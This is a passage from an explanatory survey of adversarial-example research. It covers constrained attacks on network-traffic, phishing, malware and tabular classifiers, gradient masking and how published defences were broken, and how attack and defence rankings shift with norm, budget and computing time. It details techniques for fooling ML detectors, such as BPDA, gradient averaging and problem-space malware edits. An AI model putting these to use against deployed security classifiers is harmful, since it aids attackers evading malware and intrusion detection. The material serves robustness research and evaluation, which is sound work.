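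A simplified network, based on an example of theirs, shows the problem. The detector records each connection's protocol, which is TCP or UDP, and its service, which is SSH (remote login), DNS (address lookup) or NTP (clock setting). SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. An attacker has a malicious SSH connection, and the model's gradient shows that UDP connections look more harmless to the model. An ℓ0 attack switches the protocol to UDP, and the model classifies the connection as benign. This is the smallest possible ℓ0 change, a single feature, but SSH over UDP doesn't exist in this network. Changing the service to DNS as well would make the record valid, but it would double the size of the change, and the attacker could no longer use the connection for remote login.

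Nobody had written down all such rules for the datasets, so the researchers learned them from the data with Valiant's algorithm. It starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that some real example breaks. In the simplified network, a rule has the form "the protocol is in this set, or the service is in that set", which allows 12 rules. Four real connections are enough to delete ten of them: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The two survivors are

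- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP;
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

SSH over UDP breaks the first rule and NTP over TCP breaks the second. The researchers first grouped the values of continuous features, such as packet rates, into ranges.

They then attacked models of network traffic and phishing pages, using 11 features from NSL-KDD and 10 from the phishing dataset. In the worst case, 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules. Enforcing the rules raised model accuracy by up to 34%.

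The 82% could be too high, since a learned rule may reject a valid connection just because nothing like it appeared in the data. It could also be too low, since the researchers wanted to model the least constrained attacker and so kept only the most permissive kind of rule, in which each set contains a single value. In the simplified network, the four connections would eliminate every rule of that kind, and SSH over UDP would pass as valid.

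The accuracy gain depends on how well the attacker can repair an invalid example. The researchers' repair procedure searched for new values for a limited share of the features, those that satisfied the fewest rules. If the search failed, they counted the example as correctly classified. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the limits of this procedure, and an attacker who respected the rules from the start might do better.

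Rules can also affect which attack is strongest. Examples from PGD often could not be repaired within the limit. The researchers suspected this was because PGD changes all features at once, while the rules and the repair limit favour changing only a few. They therefore designed the Constrained Saliency Projection, which follows the sign of a saliency map like JSMA's and changes only the most influential feature at each step. If their suspicion is right, an attack that ranks high without rules may rank much lower when the rules apply.

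The 2023 rankings for phishing, network traffic and malware come from attacks without such rules. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the norm layer could enforce the rules at each step. Testing this looks feasible for network traffic, because *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had already extracted rules from both NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 and built attacks that obey them. Rerunning the 576 attacks with those rules would show whether the near-perfect match between the two datasets holds.

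### Keeping the attack useful

Even a valid input may be useless to the attacker. A denial-of-service attack floods its target with packets. In NSL-KDD, the packet rates of such attacks lie between about 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while harmless traffic covers a different range that partly overlaps. Lowering the rate to 0.3 might fool the model, and the connection could still be possible, but it would no longer flood the target. In their 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues addressed this by keeping every feature within the range seen for that class of traffic. This is a sensible substitute when the original packets aren't available, but a combination of values that are each normal for a flood may not itself be a flood.

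Attacks on real software must meet stricter conditions. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between the feature space, the lists of numbers a model reads, and the problem space, the actual programs. In the problem space, the attacker must edit a program so that it produces the desired numbers and still does what the original did, and the edit must survive any preprocessing by the defender. For example, padding a program with code that never runs fails if the detector strips out unused code first.

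Edits can also change features that the attack didn't target, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, a malware writer who adds a library call to follow the gradient has to insert code, and that code may also change the file's size and several other features. The final change can be much larger than the one the attack calculated, and may even push the program back across the decision boundary. The paper describes two ways to search under these conditions. A gradient-driven search uses the gradient to choose among edits, while a problem-driven search tries out edits on the program itself.

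On MalMem, an attack's rank in feature space can be a poor guide to its practical threat. The dataset's features describe a computer's memory while a program runs, and a malware writer can influence them only by rewriting the program. The 576 attacks changed the feature values directly, so their ranking shows which attacks best move those values across the model's decision boundary. A lower-ranked attack might be easier to turn into working malware.

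Attacks on text face a similar difficulty. An attacker who wants a model to misread a favourable review as unfavourable has to keep it sounding favourable to people. Words are also discrete, so a small step along the gradient usually does not land on a word.

### Attacks built for tabular data

Records in finance and medicine have rules of the same sort, and researchers have developed attacks that take them into account during the search. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) turns each rule into a penalty that is zero only when the input obeys it. For instance, a loan application can't list more open accounts than total accounts, which gives the penalty

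$$g(x) = \max(x_{\text{open}} - x_{\text{total}},\; 0)$$

An applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts, so one with 5 open accounts out of 8 has a penalty of 0. If an attack raises the number of open accounts to 9, the penalty is 1. A gradient attack can include this penalty in its loss, so that each step balances fooling the model against obeying such rules. A checker then tests whether the finished example obeys them, and a repair step can adjust it, for example by raising the total to 9. The attack also changes only features that an applicant could change.

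The full method, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs three attacks in order of increasing compute. The first two, CPGD and CAPGD, follow gradients. The third, MOEVA, searches for adversarial examples, scoring candidates by how well they fool the model and satisfy the constraints. This order saves time if MOEVA runs only on inputs for which the gradient attacks found no valid adversarial example.

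A later paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), tested the method on four datasets and five network designs, with both ordinary and adversarial training. CAPGD produced more valid adversarial examples than the other gradient attacks. It takes its momentum and adaptive steps from attacks on images, much as Auto-PGD does, so parts of an image attack can be useful on tables if the rules are also handled. But the result doesn't show that Auto-PGD itself would rank high on tabular data, because a method that ignores the rules may produce very few valid examples even if it raises the loss quickly.

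Tabular work also uses models that the 576 attacks don't work on. Earlier comparisons had found that methods such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, often classify tabular data better than neural networks. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* argues that neural networks have become competitive on tabular data and need testing too. But a ranking of gradient attacks from any dataset is little help to an organisation that still uses trees.

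*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) applied CAA to more than 200 models in five settings from finance, healthcare and security. The benchmark compares defences, including seven adapted from work on images, and tests models trained with and without large amounts of synthetic data. It uses CAA throughout because the earlier 2024 tests of CAA had found it the most effective attack on tabular models. Those tests covered four datasets, so they can't have included all five of the benchmark's settings. Using one attack makes the models easy to compare, but the benchmark cannot show whether the ranking of attacks changes between domains such as loan applications and network traffic. If another attack is stronger in one of the settings, TabularBench will overestimate the robustness of the models there.

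## Robust and non-robust models

Adversarial training raises a model's accuracy under attack, and it can also change which attack lowers that accuracy most. Sheatsley and colleagues measured this second effect for each dataset by ranking their 576 attacks against the non-robust model and against the robust model, then correlating the two rankings.

The attack rankings for robust and non-robust models differed most under ℓ2, especially on MalMem, MNIST and FMNIST. On image data, they agreed poorly under every norm. When the researchers counted computing time as part of the budget, the rankings became more alike under ℓ2 on almost every dataset. That makes sense, because adversarial training doesn't change how long an attack step takes, so slow attacks rank low against both models. But the same reasoning should apply under ℓ0, yet there counting time made the rankings less alike, especially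 on images.

The most striking result comes from MNIST under ℓ2, with computing time ignored. The ten best attacks against the non-robust model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the robust one, so at least half of them were in the bottom quarter. If their ranks against the robust model had been random, the expected median would have been about 288, and a median of 445 or worse would occur only about 2% of the time. The ten attacks probably share components and so tend to fall in rank together, which would make such a result more likely than 2%. Still, a tester who picked an attack on the non-robust model and reused it on the robust one could have done worse than by picking at random.

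The median rank doesn't measure how much worse the attacks performed. Near-ties may account for part of the fall in rank, since the ℓ2 attacks had scored close together on the non-robust MNIST model. Sheatsley and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how far top attacks can fall, so it isn't typical of all seven datasets.

The robust models were all trained against PGD under ℓ∞, so the comparison is between ordinary training and one kind of adversarial training. It can't show whether attacks would rank the same on two robust models trained in different ways. They might rank differently again on a model trained against an ℓ2 attack.

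Training against ℓ∞ attacks may help explain why ℓ2 rankings changed so much. The listed settings for MNIST and FMNIST appear to be 30 PGD steps of 0.01, so training covers changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. That includes changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, which has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, but not changing ten pixels by 1.0, which has an ℓ2 length of only 3.2. Under ℓ2, attacks that concentrate their changes on a few pixels could therefore overtake attacks that spread them out. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for MalMem, whose step size and apparent number of steps were the same as for phishing and NSL-KDD.

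### How training changes the loss surface

The loss surface is the loss plotted against every possible input. Gradient attacks climb it, so its shape affects which of them do well. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss within $\varepsilon$ of each training input. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the highest loss nearby is $m$, then

$$0 \leq L(x+\delta, y) \leq m \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

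A small $m$ limits the peaks and valleys in the loss surface. On a smooth surface, a gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, and attacks that start from different points tend to reach similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues saw in their 100,000 restarts. Optimisers designed for rough surfaces therefore have less advantage.

This reasoning assumes that the attack used in training finds the highest loss. If it doesn't, the network can learn to make its gradients point in unhelpful directions, so that the peaks remain but the attack misses them. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model lacks useful gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that with some training settings, masking had led evaluators to overestimate the robustness of even TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. The robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2023 study was apparently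 trained against only three PGD steps, so masking may have caused its changed ranking, though Sheatsley and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Some defences, such as k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately make the loss surface rougher. This defence keeps only the largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss stays flat for a very short distance and then jumps. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that PGD succeeded against it mostly by chance, so they smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

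Each gradient in the average needs a forward and a backward pass, so one step of the attack takes 40,000 queries, twenty times AttackBench's limit for a whole attack. An attack that breaks this defence could therefore rank near the bottom in a benchmark that limits queries.

### A saturated softmax

Rounding can also make an attack fail. Multiplying both logits of the toy phishing detector by 1,000 doesn't change which one is larger, so every page keeps its classification and the adversarial examples stay the same. For the phishing page with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the logits become 2,300 and 2,000, and the softmax gives "legitimate" a probability of about $e^{-300}$, or $5 \times 10^{-131}$.

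Networks usually calculate in single precision, which has no positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, and the cross-entropy gradient is

$$(1 - 1)\cdot(1000, 0, 3000) + 0\cdot(0, 2000, 0) = (0, 0, 0)$$

The sign of zero is zero, so BIM leaves the page unchanged at any budget. An attack that raises the "legitimate" logit minus the "phishing" logit has this gradient instead:

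$$(0, 2000, 0) - (1000, 0, 3000) = (-1000, 2000, -3000)$$

A sign step of 0.06 changes the page to (0.44, 0.46, 0.54), with logits of 2,060 and 2,120, and the detector classifies it as legitimate. For this page, measured robust accuracy is 100% with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit loss, though the detector is exactly as robust as the original. PGD's random start would help only occasionally, because at a budget of 0.06 about one start in fifteen lands close enough to the boundary for any cross-entropy gradient to reappear.

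*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that models trained on voting datasets often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The attacks got zero gradients, which the researchers traced to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

A related fault arises when an attack doesn't use the loss that the defence was trained with. One defence examined by Tramèr and colleagues trained the network to move each input's internal features towards a target point for its class. The class scores (logits) were distances from those points, but the original evaluation put them through a softmax and attacked with cross-entropy. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with an attack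 that moved the features directly towards the target point of a wrong class, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

The choice of loss may also explain part of the change in the 2023 rankings. Cross-entropy did relatively better on the robust models for CIFAR-10 and MalMem, which Sheatsley and colleagues attribute partly to its use in both adversarial training and PGD. Another possible explanation is that the non-robust models for those two datasets were saturated. They had trained for 300 and 180 epochs, against 40 or fewer for the others, and long training tends to make a network more confident. Saturation would have made cross-entropy weak against them, and adversarial training would have made it more effective again by making the models less confident. Checking the size of the non-robust models' logits would help to decide between the two explanations.

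### Missing and random gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They described three types: missing or wrong gradients, random gradients, and gradients that vanish or explode in a very long computation.

Thermometer encoding produces the first type. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, pixels of 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros. Small changes therefore usually have no effect on the network's output, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as usual on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

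On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this encoding, the defence's own white-box attack left 80% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which is unusual because a transfer attack has less information about the network. BPDA lowered it to 30%, well below the nearly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had trained against the weak white-box attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

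Random defences make the gradient differ from one query to the next. Suppose increasing a feature raises the loss at an average rate of 1, but randomness in the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the noise is normally distributed, a single gradient has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients cuts the noise to 0.5 and gives the right sign 98% of the time. This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation. With $n$ queries at the same input, the attack follows

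$$\bar g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_n}{n}$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient from query $k$, for which the model makes fresh random choices. Athalye and colleagues used ten samples per step against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 0.031.

Mixup inference is a defence that blends each input with random images and averages the resulting logits. The original evaluation averaged the finished adversarial examples from several PGD runs, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained network had a reported accuracy of 42.5% without mixup, so the defence had added almost nothing.

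### Two rounds of broken defences

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models the defences' inventors had chosen. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

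Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they weakened or defeated all thirteen recent defences they selected. The table gives five of their results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. The perturbation budget is about 0.031, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

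| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | averages gradients over nearby points |
| Target points for each class | 24% | under 0.5% | aims at a wrong class's target point |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removes unstable logarithms and uses a logit loss |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | takes larger and more steps, then adds another attack |
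| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | averages gradients at each step |

Breaking the diverse ensemble took almost no new ideas. Tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 iterations instead of 10 brought it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%. The Brendel & Bethge attack succeeded on the remaining images. The original evaluation used many attacks, but BIM, PGD and a momentum version of BIM are so similar that they tend to fail together.

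The paper that introduced the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and presented the shape of the accuracy curve as evidence of real robustness. But at that budget an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% on a balanced test set with ten classes, so the attack used to measure the 40% must have been failing.

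Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adjusting it to the new defence. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients. In three of them, an attack that should be weaker does better: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The other two are that an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some inputs, and that a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate. These signs help catch faults, but their absence is only weak evidence that gradients aren't masked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a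 False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the signs miss some cases of masking in defences that inject random noise, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations have found the same faults in newer defences. Purification defences try to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier, and some do this with a diffusion model, which cleans the image in many small steps. *Auto-ART* reports that evaluations of these defences calculated incorrect gradients through those steps, and that researchers have since released code that calculates them correctly.

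*Keep It Real* (2025) tested image compression as a purification defence. One compression model, Hyperprior, masked its gradients and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Two others, designed to produce more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks, and their robustness appeared genuine. Against one of these two, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or a close second, as expected when gradients are informative. At a budget of 16/255, however, a version of BPDA that approximates the purifier with a second network sometimes beat PGD, so the best attack on a single defence can change with the budget.

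Gradient masking can also mislead privacy researchers. Model inversion attacks are attempts to reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had tested privacy defences with fixed attacks, even though the defences changed the gradients those attacks follow. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

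Testers could use adaptive attacks routinely if software could design them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could break published defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so the system that did better on the exercises did worse on the real defences. The results date from March 2025 and are weak evidence of what newer models can do. They count against the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all, though most of the real defences survived.

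### Agreement among strong attacks

Most of these failures involve defences that interfere with gradients. On a well-built adversarially trained model, all strong attacks arguably give nearly the same robust accuracy, so it hardly matters which one a tester chooses.

Earlier results support this reply well. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues and could not invalidate its claims. The model kept 47% accuracy under their attack, compared with the 46% reported a year earlier. They wrote that the choice of optimiser matters far less than running an iterative attack until it converges. The result for Mixup inference is consistent with this, because breaking the added defence left accuracy at about the level of the underlying adversarially trained network.

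The 2023 rankings don't refute the reply, because hundreds of attacks could change rank even if they all left the model with between 46% and 48% accuracy at the budget of interest. The rankings also cover the whole range of budgets and include attacks whose norm layer was designed for a different norm. Settling the matter would require each robust model's accuracy under the better attacks, as well as the attacks' ranks.

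The reply is strongest for image classifiers under ℓ∞, where most of its evidence comes from. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures of distance. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models' accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved.

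In practice, a tester also has to know that a model is well built before relying on the reply. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both included adversarial training and looked sound until someone designed a better attack. For an adversarially trained image classifier with no other defence, tested under the ℓ∞ norm it was trained for, a properly converged PGD attack is probably within a few percentage points of other strong attacks. If the model also transforms its inputs, uses randomness or trains with an unusual loss, the choice of attack can matter far more, as the fall in accuracy from 50% to 0.16% shows.

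## Norm, budget, computing time and access

Changing the threat model can change which attack or defence performs best, even when the dataset and models stay the same. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked their 576 attacks under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and for each norm they varied how much computing time counted towards the attacker's budget. On MNIST, the rankings within a norm stayed fairly similar as the weight on time changed, but rankings under different norms agreed poorly, especially those for ℓ0 and ℓ∞, which agreed least.

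### Attack rankings and the norm

Norms can rank attacks differently because some give more weight to large changes in a few features and others to small changes in many. For example, if one attack changes all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 and another changes two features by 0.9, the first perturbation is smaller under the L∞ norm and the second is smaller under the L2 norm.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
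|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 features by 0.03 | 3,072 | 92 | 1.66 | 0.03 |
| 2 features by 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.27 | 0.9 |

The first change is about 1,500 times the size of the second under ℓ0, one-thirtieth the size under ℓ∞, and nearly the same size under ℓ2.

Part of the poor agreement follows from how the researchers built their pool. For each norm, 192 of the 576 attacks have the matching norm layer. If those 192 always took the top places under their own norm and the order was otherwise random, the expected rank correlation between two norms would be −0.33. A low correlation may therefore reflect little more than attacks doing best under the norm they were built for, as most testers would expect. It doesn't show whether a loss or an optimiser that works well under ℓ∞ also works well under ℓ0.

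### Defence rankings and the norm

Defences have the same problem. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ranked 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under four norms. They ran an ensemble of attacks on 1,000 images for each model and norm, and recorded the smallest successful change to each image.

To turn those distances into a score, they defined a defence frontier, the counterpart of the attack frontier. For each image, it takes the distance from whichever model in the pool resisted longest. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's accuracy-budget curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve:

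$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} \rho_{\mathrm{def}}^\star(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_g(x_i)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and the maximum runs over all models $g$ in the pool. The second form holds because the area under a curve is the average distance. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero. Suppose two models need these changes on four images:

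| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Model Q | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Larger of the two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

Model P's DOI is 2.5/3.8, or 0.66, and model Q's is 0.84. Adding a more robust model to the pool would lower both scores but not change their order, because all scores have the same denominator. Tripling the attack ensemble's query budget from 4,000 to 12,000 left the order unchanged in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset and changed it only slightly in the other two.

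The table gives the ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

C6 is the best model under ℓ∞ but ranks in the bottom half under every other norm. C10 and C11 offer the cleanest comparison because they share a network design and come from the same developers. One was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2-trained model ranks well above the other under three norms and slightly below it under ℓ∞.

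A large difference in rank can reflect a small difference in DOI, though. Under ℓ2, the models in 6th to 16th place all have a DOI between 54% and 61%, so C6 is only about six percentage points behind the model in 6th place. The gaps are much larger under ℓ1, where C8 scores 82% and C6 scores 26%.

Applying Spearman's formula to the published scores shows how far each pair of norms agrees.

| Pair of norms | 20 CIFAR-10 models | 10 ImageNet models |
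|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ2 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | −0.36 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, the rankings under ℓ0 and ℓ∞ agree least, as they did for attacks on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ is almost useless for predicting which of these models is best under ℓ1 or ℓ2. An ImageNet leaderboard for ℓ∞ is much more useful, because models I4, I9 and I10 are in the top four under every norm.

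All ten ImageNet models had ℓ∞ training, while the CIFAR-10 pool was mixed, which explains some of the gap between the two. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ alone, the correlations between ℓ∞ and the other three norms rise to between 0.31 and 0.46, still far below the ImageNet figures.

The ImageNet pool also contains a strong group of five models, which score between 67% and 86% under ℓ2, and a weak group of five, which score between 24% and 41%. If the strong group always ranked above the weak one but the order within each was random, the expected correlation would still be 0.76. I4, I9 and I10 come from a single publication, so they are closer to one success than to three. The ImageNet result shows that a model can be strong under all four norms, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking of models of similar quality carries over from one norm to another.

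### Training on several norms at once

A developer who doesn't know which norm an attacker will use can train on several at once, as C9's developers did with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The table compares C9's robust accuracy with that of two models that were each trained on one norm, at the budgets evaluators usually use for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
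|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |

If the attacker can choose the norm, C6's accuracy is at most 7.8% and C9's is at most 36.0%. C9 is 31 points less accurate than C6 under ℓ∞ but 33 points more accurate under ℓ1, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if the attacker does have that choice.

But C11, which was trained on ℓ2 alone, beats C9 in all three columns. The norms used in training are therefore a poor guide to how broadly robust a model is, and it has to be tested under each norm. This result doesn't show that training on several norms is a mistake, because the two models come from different developers and differ in more than the training norm.

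### The size of the budget

The accuracy-budget curves of models P and Q also cross. At a budget of 0.5, P still classifies all four images correctly and Q only two. At 0.8, P misclassifies all four and Q still gets two right. P's distances are similar for every image, so its curve stays high and then drops steeply, while Q's curve falls early and then levels off.

The ranking of real models can change with the perturbation budget. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 keeps 70.3% accuracy and C9 keeps 58.9%, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger budgets and has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, I3 leads I1 by about nine points at the usual budget of 4/255, but I1 leads at larger budgets.

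RobustBench, the best-known robustness leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed budget per norm. Scionis and colleagues repeated the ranking at ten budgets to measure how much the choice of budget affects it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across those budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two.

Some of that movement in the rankings has little practical meaning. At a tiny budget, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. At a very large one, every model's accuracy is near zero, so a few images out of 1,000 can decide the order. Several CIFAR-10 models are also so close in accuracy that a difference of one or two points moves them several places. A fairer test would count only changes between budgets an attacker might plausibly have, and only where the accuracy gap is larger than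 the sampling error (about 1.5 points for 60% accuracy on 1,000 images).

The DOI avoids the choice of a single budget by weighting every budget up to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$ equally, but equal weighting is also a choice. The DOI ranks model Q above model P, yet a defender who expects changes no larger than 0.5 should prefer P. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an average over the whole curve hides where a model is strong, and advise looking at the part of the curve relevant to the intended use.

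### Adding computing time to the budget

An attack that needs days to alter one input is little use against a system that works in real time. Most evaluations ignore this and count only distance. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore extended the budget to

$$B = \|\delta\|_p + \theta\,T$$

where $T$ is the time taken to produce the adversarial example and $\theta$ is the weight on time. Setting $\theta$ to 0 gives the usual budget. The researchers raised $\theta$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

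Suppose attack X finds a change of size 0.20 in 0.30 units of time, and attack Y finds one of size 0.30 in 0.05 units of time.

| $\theta$ | Budget of attack X | Budget of attack Y | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | X |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | tie |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Y |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Y |

X saves 0.10 in distance and costs 0.25 more in time, so the order flips at $\theta$ = 0.10/0.25 = 0.4.

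The effect of $\theta$ on the MNIST rankings depended on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the rankings barely changed, and the attacks that did well at $\theta$ = 0 also did well at $\theta$ = 2. Under ℓ2, the rankings diverged gradually as $\theta$ increased. Under ℓ0, rankings that ignored time ($\theta$ = 0) differed clearly from those that gave it any weight.

An attack takes the same time whichever norm measures its result, so the different effects must come from the distances. Near-ties could explain the sudden change under ℓ0. Most attacks without an ℓ0 layer alter nearly every feature, so their ℓ0 distances are almost equal, and even a small weight on time would change their ranking. Under ℓ∞, the differences in distance may have been large compared with the differences in time, or the attacks that found small changes may also have been fast. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

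Giving time more weight also made the rankings for different datasets less alike, except under ℓ0, where it made little difference. The number of classes could be one cause. An attack that computes the full Jacobian normally needs ten backward passes per step on CIFAR-10 but two on the phishing dataset, so its time disadvantage varies by dataset.

### Distance and time have no common unit

The formula adds two quantities of different kinds, so the result depends on their units. If the times of attacks X and Y are measured in seconds (0.3 and 0.05), their order flips at $\theta$ = 0.4. If the times are in milliseconds (300 and 50), it flips at $\theta$ = 0.0004. Sheatsley and colleagues describe $\theta$ = 2 as an attacker who values speed twice as much as a small change, but that description is meaningful only once a scale for time is fixed.

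Distance has the same difficulty. An ℓ∞ change to an MNIST image can't exceed 1, while an ℓ2 change can be as large as 28. Even if both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a typical successful attack may use a much larger share of that range under one norm than the other. The same $\theta$ can therefore weight time more heavily under one norm than the other, which may partly explain why ℓ∞ rankings barely moved.

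Computing time also depends on the machine. Running every attack in one framework made the comparison fair on the researchers' server, which had four powerful graphics processors. On different hardware, or with a larger network, the share of time spent running the model rather than the attack's own code could change.

Cinà et al. and Scionis et al. count queries, a measure that doesn't depend on hardware. But it counts forward and backward passes equally, though backward passes usually take longer, and it leaves out any computation the attack does outside the model.

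Queries and distance have no common unit, so AttackBench limits the number of queries and then compares distances alone. If attacks X and Y return nothing until they finish, a time limit of 0.10 leaves only Y, while a limit of 0.30 allows both and X wins with the smaller change. A limit is easier to justify than a weight because a real attacker may have a deadline or a fixed computing budget, but few attackers could say how much extra distortion they would accept to save a second. The weighted sum is still useful for testing whether a ranking is sensitive to time, which was mostly how the 2023 study used it.

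### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

The 2023 study and the 2026 defence rankings used only white-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool of gradient-based attacks doesn't faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients.

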